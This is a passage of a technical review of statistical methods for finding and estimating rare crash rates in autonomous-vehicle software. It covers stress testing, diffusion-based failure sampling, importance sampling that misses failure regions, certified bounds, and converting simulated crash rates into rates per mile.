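- When it had the right of way, the software did not slow down for aggressive drivers approaching from the side until they were already in its path. This caused several crashes at roundabouts.
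- While turning left on a green light, the car stopped in the middle of the junction for a car on the cross street that was facing a red light. The prediction software ignored traffic lights.

Autoware's manual already listed the third fault as a limitation, so finding it again supports the method but gave the developers no new information. In the first and third cases the car stopped without hitting anything, so they don't count toward the crash rate, and a tester who recorded only crashes would have missed them.

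The group also drove a Lincoln with Autoware.Universe among virtual traffic at Mcity, where it crashed in ways similar to those in the simulation. In one run, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still hit it. For the licence-style test, they drove a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5. Using its own sensors, the Tesla passed all ten cases, five with a dummy car turning left across its path and five with a dummy child crossing the road. Both dummies were mounted on low robotic platforms. The result shows that the test works on a commercial car whose software the testers can't access, but it is weak evidence that the Tesla is safe. A car that failed a third of such cases would still pass five in a row about 13% of the time.

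## A commercial truck: stress testing and diffusion sampling in 2026

Most of the driving software in the experiments so far was either a simple set of equations or open source, like Apollo and Autoware. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (July 2026) searched for crashes in Torc Robotics' planner for an automated truck. Torc helped to fund the study and employs three of its nine authors. The others are at Stanford. Warner, Eddy and colleagues describe the study as the first to use either of its two search methods on a commercial planner.

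One method, adaptive stress testing (AST), searches for the most likely failure. Koren and colleagues applied it to the pedestrian crossing. The other, diffusion-based failure sampling, aims to generate many different failures in the same proportions as they would occur in ordinary driving.

### A truck that misjudges a car's position

In the test, a car cuts in ahead of the truck on a simulated highway. At every time step, the search adds lengthwise and sideways errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position, and it controls nothing else. The unmodified planner generates many candidate paths, picks one using a ranked list of rules, and has safety overrides. An episode counts as a failure if the truck hits the car.

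The base distribution p is a normal distribution centred on zero. Its standard deviation lengthwise is 1 metre plus 2% of the lengthwise distance, and its standard deviation sideways is 0.2 metres plus 0.625% of the sideways distance. For a car 50 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the side, the standard deviations are 2 metres and 22 centimetres.

These numbers are requirements for the sensors, not measurements of them. Real sensor errors are skewed, expensive to measure and specific to the hardware, so Warner and colleagues treat p as an upper limit. They argue that sensors meeting the requirement will have errors no larger than the simulated ones, so the real truck should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

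That argument covers the size of the errors but not how long they last. The model draws the error at each step independently, so errors to the left and right mostly cancel out. Under p, the chance that the perceived position is more than one standard deviation too far left for 20 steps in a row is about 10⁻¹⁶. A camera mounted at a slightly wrong angle could cause such a run of errors on every trip, with no single error large enough to look suspicious.

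With random errors, a planner based on the Intelligent Driver Model hit the car in 40.1% of episodes. Torc's planner had no collisions in 2,000 episodes, which took 26 hours to simulate, so with 95% confidence its collision rate is below about 0.15% per cut-in. This is a weak bound, because a rate of 0.15% would mean a collision about every 5,000 miles if trucks met closing cut-ins as often as cars did in the Michigan recordings (every 7.64 miles).

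### Training a network to generate failures

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) introduced the second method in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. It uses a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. During training, a program gradually mixes random noise into each example until only noise remains, and the network learns to reverse this a little at a time. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a new example.

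Here each example is a complete sequence of position errors, labelled with a robustness score, the smallest distance between the truck and the car. After training, the tester can request a sequence with a chosen score. In the Torc study, the method works like this:

1. Draw 500 error sequences from p, simulate a cut-in with each, and record the smallest distance.
2. Set a threshold at the distance that separates the worst 30% of episodes from the rest.
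3. Train the diffusion model on the sequences below the threshold.
4. Request 500 new sequences with distances between zero and the threshold, and simulate them.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches zero or the simulation budget runs out.

Suppose the worst 30% of the first batch came within 6 metres of the car. The tester then requests distances from 0 to 6 metres. A sequence requested for 1 metre may come no closer than 4 metres, because the model has not been trained on such a close pass. The simulator measures the true distance, and the model trains on that. If the worst 30% of the second batch came within 3 metres, the tester next requests distances from 0 to 3 metres.

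The threshold tightens in stages, as in subset simulation. But the network generates each new sequence from scratch instead of making small changes to a survivor, so it can keep sampling two separate groups of failures. Its target is p restricted to the failures, which is also the ideal proposal for importance sampling. However, only the first batch comes from p. The model generates the later ones, and no step corrects them towards p, so early errors in the proportions of different failures may persist.

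Delecki and colleagues checked those proportions on problems where plain sampling could produce reference failures. For a simulated lunar lander, collecting 1,000 reference failures took two billion runs, or 520 days on one processor core. For a system that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground, ten million runs were enough. They then gave each search method 100,000 simulations. Coverage is the share of reference failures with at least one generated failure nearby.

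| Problem | Method | Runs that fail after training | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Diffusion sampling | 67% | 88% |
| Lunar lander | AST | 91% | 3% |
| F-16 | Diffusion sampling | 69% | 98% |
| F-16 | AST | 41% | 0.2% |

AST made the lander fail more often, but nearly always in the same way.

### Collisions with Torc's truck

Both searches trained on 1,000 episodes before the test.

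| Method | Test episodes | Share ending in a collision | Computing cost per collision | Average log-probability of the collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | $0.023 | −2,870 |
| Diffusion sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.518 | −1,491 |

Warner and colleagues emphasize that AST and diffusion sampling both found collisions in 300 episodes, while random sampling found none in 2,000. Counting training episodes, the comparison is 1,300 against 2,000. Diffusion sampling still clearly helped, since its 3% collision rate is about 20 times the upper limit from random sampling. Including training, and counting only cloud computing at $1.20 an hour, AST cost about $17, diffusion sampling $20 and random sampling $31.

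Diffusion sampling produced far fewer failures on the truck than on the lander, probably because it had 1,000 simulations to learn from instead of 100,000. If each batch only narrowed the search to the worst 30% of the one before, two batches would reach the worst 9% of random episodes, and it would take six to reach the worst 0.15%. The researchers say a limit on total simulation time kept them from training longer.

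### Why AST's collisions are so unlikely

The log-probability in the table is the sum of log p over every step up to the collision. The averages differ by about 1,380, so at face value a typical AST collision is about 10⁵⁹⁹ times less likely than a typical diffusion one. Part of the gap may come from longer episodes, which add more terms to the sum, but AST's error sequences are clearly much more unusual.

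AST is designed to find the most likely failure, so it is surprising that diffusion sampling found more likely ones. The reward probably explains much of this. It subtracted 5,000 points for a safe episode, plus 1,000 for every metre between the truck and the car. A search that used errors as likely as the diffusion sampler's and crashed 3% of the time would average below −6,300 points, while one that crashes nearly every time with very unlikely errors averages around −3,100. Until AST finds a likely sequence that also causes a crash reliably, it earns a higher reward from unlikely ones.

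In trial runs of 300 episodes, AST's share of collisions ranged from 3% to 100%, depending on the settings of the learning algorithm and the reward.

Warner and colleagues describe the diffusion failures as about as likely as random episodes, but the two sums are not directly comparable because the sum for a failure stops at impact, while a random episode without a collision runs to the end. With the car 50 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the side, a typical error adds about −2 to the sum at each step, so a random run of 100 steps would total about −200. A run with equally typical errors that ended in a collision at step 60 would total about −120. If a run that ended at step 60 totalled −200 instead, its errors were less likely per step than those of the random run.

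The 94.6% and the 3.1% show how well each search learned to cause collisions and are not crash rates. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the Norwegian certification company DNV, recommends importance weights whenever testers have deliberately chosen risky scenarios. Despite its title, the Torc study computes no such weights. Its only evidence about frequency is the upper limit of 0.15% from random sampling, which applies only to this cut-in with these simulated errors.

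### Which collisions could the truck have avoided?

The 300 diffusion episodes included nine collisions and ten near misses, in which the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds. The researchers labelled four of the collisions unavoidable because the truck would have had to decelerate at more than 7 metres per second squared to avoid impact, which is more than its brakes can deliver. They labelled the other five planner failures.

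Both labels may be misleading. On average, the required deceleration passed 7 only 0.23 seconds before impact, but the time to collision had dropped below 1.5 seconds more than two seconds before impact. A truck that knew where the car was might have braked in time to avoid some of the four collisions. In the other five, the brakes could still have prevented the collision, but the planner was working from false positions. Those collisions may therefore result from a sensor requirement that allows errors too large for any planner to handle.

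### Three patterns in 300 crashes

A developer can't learn much from 300 separate sequences of errors, so Warner and colleagues looked for what AST's collisions had in common. They used principal component analysis, which finds a few patterns that can be combined to reproduce a large set of data. For example, if the sideways errors in three collisions were (0, 1, 2), (0, 2, 4) and (0, 3, 6) over three steps, all of them would be multiples of the single pattern (0, 1, 2).

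The collisions fell into three groups. For each group, the researchers converted the typical combination of patterns back into one error sequence, which they call an eigenfailure. These sequences caused collisions in every scenario the researchers tried, and a developer can replay all three in minutes after a software change. The trained AST search also caused a collision in all 200 episodes in which the researchers moved the cut-in 5 metres closer or farther away.

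The analysis also exposed a weakness in AST. To cause the collision, the errors had to shift the car's perceived position to the left, but AST first shifted it to the right for no benefit. Warner and colleagues attribute this to the way reinforcement learning maximises its reward. But these errors lower the log-probability, so a search that maximised its reward would have avoided them. It seems more likely that training stopped too early or got stuck.

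Their conclusion that lengthwise errors matter more than sideways ones is also doubtful. They base it on lengthwise errors varying more from one collision to the next, but collisions that depended on a particular lengthwise error would tend to share it. The sideways errors were consistent across collisions, and the researchers say the shift to the left was necessary.

### Tilting the input and the outcome together

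Diffusion sampling has to train a new model for each new kind of failure. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, train one model and reuse it. Each training example pairs an input x, such as throttle and brake over time, with the trace y that the system produced in response. DiffTilt then tilts the model towards failures of whichever requirement the tester chooses:

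q(x, y) = p(x, y) exp(βS(x, y)) / Z.

Here p is the learned model, S is a second network's estimate of how close the pair is to failure, β is the strength of the tilt, and Z rescales the result. Zhao and colleagues used the same formula for cut-ins, with 1/TTC in place of S.

Khandait and colleagues prove that if every failure scores at least m points higher than every safe pair, the share of failures under q is at least

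1 / (1 + e^(−βm) (1 − μ)/μ),

where μ is their share under p. With μ = 10⁻⁴ and m = 1, that is 1.5% for β = 5 and 69% for β = 10. In practice no score separates failures perfectly. They also prove a weaker result: the tilt raises the share of failures as long as failures tend to score higher.

They tilt the pair because a failure may need both a rare input and a rare trace for that input. If one input in 1,000 is dangerous and one in 1,000 of its possible traces fails, the probability of failure is one in a million. A search that changes only the inputs can raise this to one in 1,000 at best. But they show that in a deterministic simulator, where each input has only one trace, tilting the pair amounts to tilting the inputs. At least two of their three benchmarks are deterministic.

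DiffTilt had mixed results against FReaK, an existing falsification method that approximates the system with linear equations. On a simulated automatic transmission, FReaK found violations of all ten requirements in every run, while DiffTilt never found any for three of them. Two of those three concern gear changes, where many different inputs get the same score, so the search has no slope to follow.

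In a test with five cars following one another, DiffTilt needed 10 to 18 simulations to break the requirement most favourable to it, compared with about 110 for FReaK. DiffTilt's count excludes the 4,000 simulated runs used to train its model. FReaK needed about 350 simulations to break all six car-following requirements, so DiffTilt saves simulations only if the tester reuses its model many times.

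DiffTilt did best with a tractor-trailer, finding a failure in all 60 runs, compared with 33 for FReaK. But the requirement in that test was that the vehicle never reaches its destination, so each failure was a successful manoeuvre, not a crash. DiffTilt also received a continuous measure of how close the vehicle was to its destination, which FReaK can't use.

The tilt in DiffTilt's formula gives the ratio of p to q up to the constant Z, but failure rates estimated from it would not apply to ordinary driving, because p describes randomly generated inputs. Khandait and colleagues also warn that a strong tilt can magnify the model's errors. They therefore run every chosen input in the simulator itself and report only failures that occur there.

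### What practitioners said

In May 2026, Song and colleagues reported how testers at a long-established carmaker viewed research methods of this kind. The testers already used techniques similar to subset simulation, but found them limited in scenarios with many variables. They thought the evolutionary fuzzer AutoFuzz was promising, but the company could not yet run it at scale because many of the company's test scenarios are recordings that its tools can't freely alter.

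Their most common doubt was about realism. They questioned methods that alter individual pixels of camera images, because a real camera might never record the results. But they took seriously a method that puts misleading patterns on a pedestrian's clothes, because they had seen clothing colour cause perception software to miss people. They also asked for a common framework for comparing methods, which would help with the weak baselines in much of this research.

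Five of the practitioners rated 12 open questions. The two rated highest, at 4.4 out of 5, were how to test an end-to-end system and how to show that the testing is complete. In such a system, a neural network handles most of the processing from sensor data to driving decisions. From 1,389 papers, Song and colleagues selected 16 on the first question, all about generating dangerous scenarios, and one on the second. This is one company's view, but it suggests that researchers have concentrated on finding failures and neglected when to stop testing.

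End-to-end systems would also make the Torc experiment harder to repeat. The search changed the car's position that the perception software sent to the planner, and an end-to-end system may have no such position. A tester would then have to alter the camera images, which contain millions of values, instead of two values per step.

### What operators publish

Operators have published little about how they weight simulated results against real driving. The industry has no consensus on how to show that a vehicle is ready for the road, according to Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025).

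*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria Waymo uses to approve a software release. One criterion compares a predicted collision rate per million miles, broken down by severity, with that of human drivers. The prediction draws on collisions and near-collisions observed in driving and on counterfactual simulations, which replay a recorded event with something changed.

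A rate built this way may not need importance weights, because the events come from real driving in their natural proportions. If a fleet drives 2 million miles and replays turn six near misses into collisions, the predicted rate is three collisions per million miles. However, the fleet has to encounter a situation before anyone can replay it. Favarò and colleagues publish no targets and, in describing this criterion, do not explain how they weigh simulated events against observed ones.

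Waymo judges deliberately difficult scenarios separately, comparing the car's results with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver. It sets a minimum score for each group of scenarios instead of calculating a rate. Another criterion is how often testers still discover new scenarios that could cause serious injuries. This is a sensible use for search methods because it doesn't treat the number of failures found as a frequency.

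Waymo's researchers maintain that nobody can yet add up every source of risk into a single number. Zoox (2026), a robotaxi company, does so by combining risks from the driving software, the vehicle and fleet operations. It uses simulation and real driving to estimate the miles driven per collision, injury or fatality, and the result must meet a target before any safety-relevant software release. According to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026), the company weights its human benchmark to match the mix of roads its robotaxis use. This corrects the human side of the comparison for exposure, but the simulated side needs a correction too. A single figure makes it clear whether a release meets the target, but outsiders can judge that figure only if they know how much of the evidence is simulated and how the company chose the simulated traffic.

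## Estimates that come out too low: missed failure regions

A simulated crash rate can be badly wrong even when the traffic model is right. If the proposal distribution q leaves out one of the ways a system fails, the estimate is nearly always close to the rate of the remaining failures, with a narrow confidence interval.

### Two ways to fail, one of them missed

Suppose a system fails when the normal variable from the first section, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is above 5 or below −4.5. The variable might be a sensor error that causes a crash if it is too large in either direction. Failures above 5 have a probability of 2.9×10⁻⁷ and failures below −4.5 a probability of 3.4×10⁻⁶, so the true failure probability μ is 3.7×10⁻⁶.

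A tester who knows only about the failures above 5 would draw from a normal distribution with mean 5, which worked very well when those were the only failures. With 10,000 draws, about half fail. The estimate is near 2.9×10⁻⁷, with a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 4%, but the true probability is 13 times higher.

About one draw in 10²¹ from this proposal falls below −4.5. Its importance weight would be at least e³⁵, or about 1.6×10¹⁵, so one such draw in a sample of 10,000 would raise the estimated probability to at least 160 billion. Rare overestimates like this one balance the usual underestimates and keep the method unbiased.

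The repair is to draw half the values from a normal distribution centred on 5 and half from one centred on −4.5. The weight divides the ordinary density φ(x) by the average of the two:

w(x) = φ(x) / [½φ(x − 5) + ½φ(x + 4.5)].

A draw at 5.2 then has a weight of 2.7×10⁻⁶ and a draw at −4.7 a weight of 3.3×10⁻⁵. Neither can dominate the sum.

| Proposal | Usual estimate from 10,000 draws | Reported 90% half-width | Draws needed for a true half-width of 30% |
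|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on 5 | 2.9×10⁻⁷ | 4% | about 10²³ |
| Centred on −4.5 | 3.4×10⁻⁶ | 4% | about 4×10²⁰ |
| Half on each | 3.7×10⁻⁶ | 5% | about 280 |
| 90% centred on 5, 10% ordinary | 2.9×10⁻⁷ | 4% | about 75 million |
| Plain sampling | 0 | none | about 8 million |

Of the four importance samplers, the only one with the right answer reports the widest interval.

### Why the usual checks pass

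Suppose a tester runs two systems on the same 10,000 draws from the proposal centred on 5. One system fails only above 5, and the other also fails below −4.5. The two systems give identical results in every run unless one of the draws falls below −4.5, and the chance of that is about 10⁻¹⁷. Any statistic the tester computes from those results is then the same for both systems, although the second system's failure probability is 13 times the first's.

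The sample variance and the relative half-width therefore can't serve as warnings. Neither can the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw² over the failures, which measures how evenly the weight is spread. Here it is about 1,500, which looks good.

Arief, Bai and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021). Their system fails above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and they sample only around γ. The example above has γ = 5 and k = 0.9. As γ grows, the true relative variance grows exponentially, but the value measured from a sample very probably grows only in proportion to γ. In the example, the average squared weight of the failures, divided by the square of the estimate, is about 6.7 when measured from the sample and about 4×10²¹ with the true values.

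A tester can also check whether the weights of all the draws, including the safe ones, average close to 1, as they should in theory. For the proposal centred on 5, a sample of 10,000 will usually give an average much less than 1, because the proposal hardly covers ordinary conditions. But the average is equally low for the system that fails only above 5, even though the estimate for that system is right.

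Evidence from outside the sample can expose the error. A million plain draws are too few to measure a probability of 3.7×10⁻⁶ well, but they would produce three or four failures on average, whereas the faulty estimate predicts 0.3. A tester can also repeat the estimate with a proposal built from a different search. If the two estimates disagree, at least one has missed something, but they can agree and both be too low if the searches favour the same kind of crash.

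### How an adaptive search settles on one region

Few testers would choose a one-sided proposal on purpose, but the cross-entropy method can arrive at one by itself.

Suppose each batch has 1,000 draws, the method fits a single normal distribution to the worst 100, and the score is the distance to the nearer failure threshold. In the first batch, drawn from ordinary conditions, about 74 of the worst 100 draws are negative and 26 are positive, and their average is −0.8. The next batch is centred on −0.8, and on average fewer than one of its worst 100 draws is positive. If none is, the weighted average moves to about −2.4. Later batches move it to about −4.7, so the estimate misses the failures above 5 and ends up 8% too low.

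That run happens to find the more likely region. If the tester instead starts from a proposal centred on 3, perhaps because an earlier version of the software failed on that side, the method settles near 5.2 and the estimate is 13 times too low. The importance weights can't correct this, because they apply only to failures that appear in a batch. Feng and colleagues had the same problem when their network trained on its own traffic.

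Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this underestimation in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, using a made-up two-dimensional problem with two important failure regions. They knew where the system failed, so they could compute a reference value. Cross-entropy with a single normal distribution gave estimates about 50% too low, even though its reported relative error stayed under 5% in all but the rarest case. Multilevel splitting, the staged method used on OpenPilot, gave estimates 30% to 40% too low.

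Cross-entropy with a mixture of two normal distributions did well, but a tester of real driving software doesn't know how many distributions to use. In a second problem, the system failed everywhere outside a five-dimensional ball, so failures lay in every direction. Mixtures of 25, 50 and 75 normal distributions all gave estimates below the true value, though using more distributions brought the estimates closer to it.

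### A centre for every region

Under the theory of rare events, the tester places the centres at dominating points. For independent normal variables with equal spread, a dominating point is the most likely failure a in a failure region, provided the rest of the region lies beyond the flat boundary that passes through a at right angles to the line from the average situation to a. In the one-dimensional example, the dominating points are 5 and −4.5.

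If the proposal is a normal distribution centred on a, the weight is

w(x) = exp(|a|²/2 − a·x).

Beyond the boundary, a·x is at least |a|², so no failure there has a weight above exp(−|a|²/2), which is 3.7×10⁻⁶ for a = 5. A failure on the near side of the boundary has no such limit, which is how the weight of 10¹⁵ arises. A mixture with one centre per dominating point keeps the weight of every failure small, because at least one component covers each failure.

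Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that the mixture often need not include every failure region. Suppose the second region began at −7 instead of −4.5. It would then contribute about one part in 220,000 of the failure probability, so leaving it out would barely change the estimate. By the variance formula, the proposal centred on 5 would still need about 6×10²³ draws to reach the precision calculated in the first section, because the formula includes the enormous weights of draws below −7, which would almost never occur. In practice, 170 draws would give that precision.

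Bai and colleagues therefore propose judging a method by the probability that its estimate is close to the truth after a moderate number of draws. They prove that, under standard assumptions, centring on only the most significant dominating points is enough to meet this criterion as failures become rarer. They present the criterion as a complement to the older one for problems where finding every dominating point is infeasible, and warn that it carries a risk of underestimation.

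The argument helps only a tester who knows which failure region is most likely. Identifying that region is usually the hard part when the system is a black box. Adaptive stress testing often returns to the same failure and doesn't settle which region is most likely.

### Learning where the system is safe

Arief, Huang and colleagues designed their method, Deep-PrAE, to err only by overestimating the probability of failure. It relies on the assumption of orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a scene ends in failure, so does every scene that is at least as extreme in all its variables. It follows that if a scene is safe, every milder scene is safe too.

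Suppose two variables describe how hard the car ahead brakes and how fast the gap is closing, both in standard deviations from normal. Tests at (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) were all safe. The test at (2, 2) shows without another simulation that (1.5, 1.8) is also safe, because both values are lower. None of the three tests shows that (2.5, 1.5) is safe, so the method counts it as a failure until a test shows otherwise. The points shown to be safe form a staircase-shaped region. Everything outside it forms an outer approximation, a set certain to contain every failure, so its probability is an upper bound on μ.

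A staircase has many corners, and each can add a dominating point. So the method smooths it:

1. Collect scenes with any search method, and label each safe or failed.
2. Train a neural network to tell them apart.
3. Lower the network's threshold for calling a scene a failure until everything it calls safe lies inside the staircase.
4. Find the likeliest scene that the network calls a failure, set aside everything beyond the flat boundary through it, and repeat on what is left until nothing remains.
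5. Draw from a mixture of normal distributions centred on those points, and add up the weights of the draws that the network calls failures.

On the two-dimensional problem, the staircase produced 64 dominating points and the network produced the correct number, 2. The upper bound always contained the true value, even though the training scenes came from the cross-entropy run that had found only one region. In the rarest case, the upper bound's relative error was about 40%. Judged by relative error, the usual diagnostic, it would have looked less reliable than the cross-entropy estimate, which was wrong by half.

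### What the certificate promises

Arief and colleagues give this procedure a guarantee they call a relaxed efficiency certificate. The full certificate requires the estimate to be within a chosen relative distance of μ, at a chosen confidence, with a number of draws that grows no faster than some power of log(1/μ). If μ falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, that logarithm doubles, while plain sampling needs 10,000 times as many draws.

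The relaxed certificate requires only that the estimate is unlikely to fall more than the chosen distance below μ. It puts no limit on how far above μ the estimate may be. A program that always answered 1 would meet the definition, so the practical value of the result depends on how well the network has learned the boundary. The guarantee also has conditions:

- The failure set must be orthogonally monotone.
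- The tester must know the base distribution, and its tails must be light, like those of a normal distribution.
- A scene must either always fail or never fail.
- The search must find every dominating point of the learned set, which must itself satisfy some technical conditions.

Monotonicity is the most doubtful of these conditions for driving. In the earlier example of the pedestrian behind the van, someone who sets off after 1 second gets hit at 2 metres a second, but at 3 metres a second is already 3 metres past the car's centre line when it arrives. The faster pedestrian is the more extreme case but is safe. Apollo also behaved differently in identical runs, which breaks the third condition.

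Arief and colleagues tested the method on a problem where monotonicity is plausible. A car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model followed a human driver for a minute, and 15 normally distributed variables described how that driver's acceleration changed. They checked monotonicity by plotting crashes against pairs of variables, and it appeared to hold. In one setting, the staircase had 5,644 dominating points and the network had 42.

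Plain sampling produced no crashes, so there was no reference answer. Splitting and cross-entropy with a single normal distribution both gave lower estimates than cross-entropy with 64 normal distributions, which suggests that both were too low. The researchers report that 1,000 runs were enough for a relative error of about 1% in a test of whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸. That 1% is the precision of the upper or lower bound, not the distance between the bound and the crash rate.

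### Deep Importance Sampling on traffic signs

An upper bound that is ten times too high can't help a developer choose between two similar versions of the software. Arief, Cen and colleagues addressed this with Deep Importance Sampling in *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*. The method still trains a network, finds dominating points and builds a mixture on them. But it doesn't push the network's boundary outwards, and it runs the real system on every final draw and counts only actual failures.

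The network's mistakes therefore no longer enter the sum directly, but they still affect where the mixture samples. If a kind of failure is missing from the network's training data, the mixture may have no centre near it, and the estimate can be too low, as in the two-sided example. The researchers acknowledge that their correctness certificate is much weaker than Deep-PrAE's.

The original study tested a traffic-sign classifier that was 98.7% accurate on a standard benchmark. It took images that the classifier labeled correctly, added random noise to each of the 1,024 pixels, and estimated how often the noise caused a mistake. The extended study, *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), added a driving test in which one car cuts in ahead of the automated car while another follows close behind. The table shows how many runs were needed to reach a relative error of 10% on the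 signs and 20% in the driving test.

| Test | Method | Runs needed | Estimate divided by the plain-sampling answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, stronger noise | Plain sampling | 90,239 | 1 |
| | Deep Importance Sampling | 44,204 | 0.91 |
| | Deep-PrAE upper bound | 21,203 | 10.02 |
| Signs, weaker noise | Plain sampling | 18.2 million | 1 |
| | Deep Importance Sampling | 418,983 | 1.02 |
| | Deep-PrAE upper bound | 118,370 | 14.26 |
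| Cut-in with a car behind | Plain sampling | 431,210 | 1 |
| | Deep Importance Sampling | 178,832 | 1.01 |
| | Deep-PrAE upper bound | 32,044 | 5.33 |
| | Upper bound, retrained in rounds | 40,231 | 2.49 |

Neither study ran cross-entropy on these tests, so the evidence on how it compares comes from the earlier Deep-PrAE experiments.

Deep Importance Sampling came close to the plain-sampling estimate in all three tests. Its agreement to within 2% on the weaker noise is partly luck. The error rate there was about 2×10⁻⁶, so 18 million plain runs would contain about 36 mistakes, which gives the plain-sampling estimate a standard error of about 17%.

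The gain was large only for the rarest failures. With the stronger noise, the method needed about half as many runs as plain sampling, but its network had also trained on 40,000 labelled images. Counting those images, the totals are about 84,000 for the method and 90,000 for plain sampling. The extended study reports a saving of up to 659 times for even rarer errors, but for the rarest the plain-sampling count comes from a formula, because the runs would have taken too long. A missed failure region would be hardest to notice in the settings where plain sampling was not run.

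The researchers also stopped the search for dominating points early. They used the first 100, which took 72 hours to find, and report that the full number was much larger. The search finds the most likely points first, so this is the kind of omission that Bai and colleagues defend. The comparison with plain sampling suggests that the omission did little harm in this test.

### Using knowledge of the scene in pre-crash systems

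Yang, Imberg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of adaptive sampling methods in scenario generation*, compared importance sampling with active sampling for assessing pre-crash safety systems such as driver assistance. Active sampling uses the results so far to decide which scenarios to simulate next. They scored both methods by root mean squared error against a reference answer, so they could have noticed an estimate that was precise but too low.

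They tested two ways of using what engineers already know. One, adaptive sample space reduction, skips scenarios whose outcomes can be inferred from earlier simulations. For example, if a driver who looks away for two seconds still avoids the crash, an engineer might know that a one-second glance would be safe too. Adding this method to active sampling reduced the error by up to 90%. If error shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations, matching that reduction by running more simulations would take up to a hundred times as many.

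The other, stratification, divides the scenarios into groups and samples from each. It improved both methods, with or without the reduction. Active sampling was more efficient than importance sampling only when neither addition was used. Otherwise, importance sampling did as well. Larger batches shortened the waiting time but required more simulations for the same accuracy.

These results suggest that a tester gains more from knowledge of the scene than from the choice between the two samplers. Stratification can help prevent missed failure regions, because sampling positive and negative sensor errors separately ensures that the tester covers both, though the tester can still miss a small region within either group. Sample space reduction can cause the tester to miss a region if the engineer's rule for dropping scenarios is wrong, because the dropped scenarios are never sampled.

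### Ordinary driving in the mixture, and the bounds of 2026

A tester who doesn't know what the proposal has missed can use the defensive mixture from the first section (fourth row of the first table). Its weights can't exceed 10, and the number of draws needed falls from 10²³ to 75 million. That is still nine times as many as plain sampling needs, because only a tenth of the draws can land in the missed region.

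With 10,000 draws, the chance of finding the missed region is about 1 in 300, so the tester will almost always report 2.9×10⁻⁷. In the rare run that does find it, the estimate jumps to about 0.001. This is far too high, but it at least shows the tester that something is missing.

The first section described the upper bound that Dietrich and colleagues derive from the largest possible weight. In full, for N draws, an allowed error probability β and a largest possible weight W, the failure probability is, with confidence 1 − β, at most

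average of 1_F w + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results. The last term covers failures that the sample did not contain. In the two-sided example with N = 10,000, β = 0.1 and W = 10, it is 0.007, about 1,900 times the true failure probability. The bound is therefore correct despite the missed region, but it says little. Ten thousand plain draws without a failure would give a bound 30 times tighter, 0.00023.

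As in the first section, the tester can make W very small by assuming that the system fails only above 5. The formula then gives an upper bound of about 3.1×10⁻⁷ at 90% confidence, but the true probability is 12 times higher. The error comes from W, which is no longer the largest possible weight. The guarantee also requires independent draws from a proposal fixed in advance, so the simulations used to design the proposal can't count towards N.

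Dietrich and colleagues checked their bound against 100 million plain samples on two systems. The failure probability was 0.845% for adaptive cruise control and about 1.37% for a simulated quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors. For the quadrotor, a million draws gave a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain sampling. The learned failure set for the quadrotor missed some failures, but 85% of the draws came from the base distribution, where failures were common enough to appear thousands of times.

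Failures in both tests were thousands of times more common than those in the two-sided example. The bound in the cruise-control test also can't keep shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/N indefinitely. Some draws from the mixture are always safe, so V never reaches zero, and with enough draws the square-root term dominates.

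## From a simulated crash rate to a rate on real roads

Even if a tester finds every failure region and runs enough episodes for a narrow confidence interval, the result is still a crash rate per episode in simulated traffic. Converting it to crashes per mile of real driving requires information from outside the simulation, and errors in that information can easily shift the estimate by more than the width of the interval.

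### From episodes to miles

When all episodes cover the same distance, dividing the crash rate per episode by that distance gives the crash rate per mile. On the simulated highway, 1.58×10⁻⁷ crashes per 400 metres is equivalent to 6.4×10⁻⁷ per mile.

When simulated trips stop at a crash, the tester has to weight the distances as well as the crashes, because adversarial traffic shortens the average trip. Suppose a lap is 2 miles long and half of the test laps end in a crash, on average at the halfway point. The average test lap is then 1.5 miles. In ordinary traffic nearly every lap runs its full 2 miles, so a weighted crash probability of 3×10⁻⁶ per lap gives a rate of 1.5×10⁻⁶ per mile. Dividing by the 1.5 miles driven in the test would give 2×10⁻⁶, which is a third too high.

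To turn the result of testing one situation into a crash rate, we also need the exposure, which is how often a vehicle meets that situation per mile. The crash rate is each situation's exposure times its crash probability, added up over all situations. In the table below, the cut-in figures come from the Michigan studies, and the crash probability for the pedestrian situation comes from the earlier example of the parked van. The other numbers are invented.

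| Situation | Encounters per million miles | Crash probability per encounter | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing cut-in | 131,000 | 7.4×10⁻⁷ | 0.10 |
| Hard braking by the car ahead | 20,000 | 5×10⁻⁶ | 0.10 |
| Pedestrian emerging from behind a van | 100 | 2×10⁻³ | 0.20 |

The total is 0.4 crashes per million miles, or one crash every 2.5 million miles. The rarest of the three situations contributes half of that total, and its exposure is the hardest to measure.

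Exposure and crash probability must refer to the same event. In the Michigan recordings, the gap was shrinking in only 43% of lane changes. A tester who multiplied the crash probability for cut-ins with a shrinking gap by the frequency of all cut-ins would overstate the rate by a factor of 2.3.

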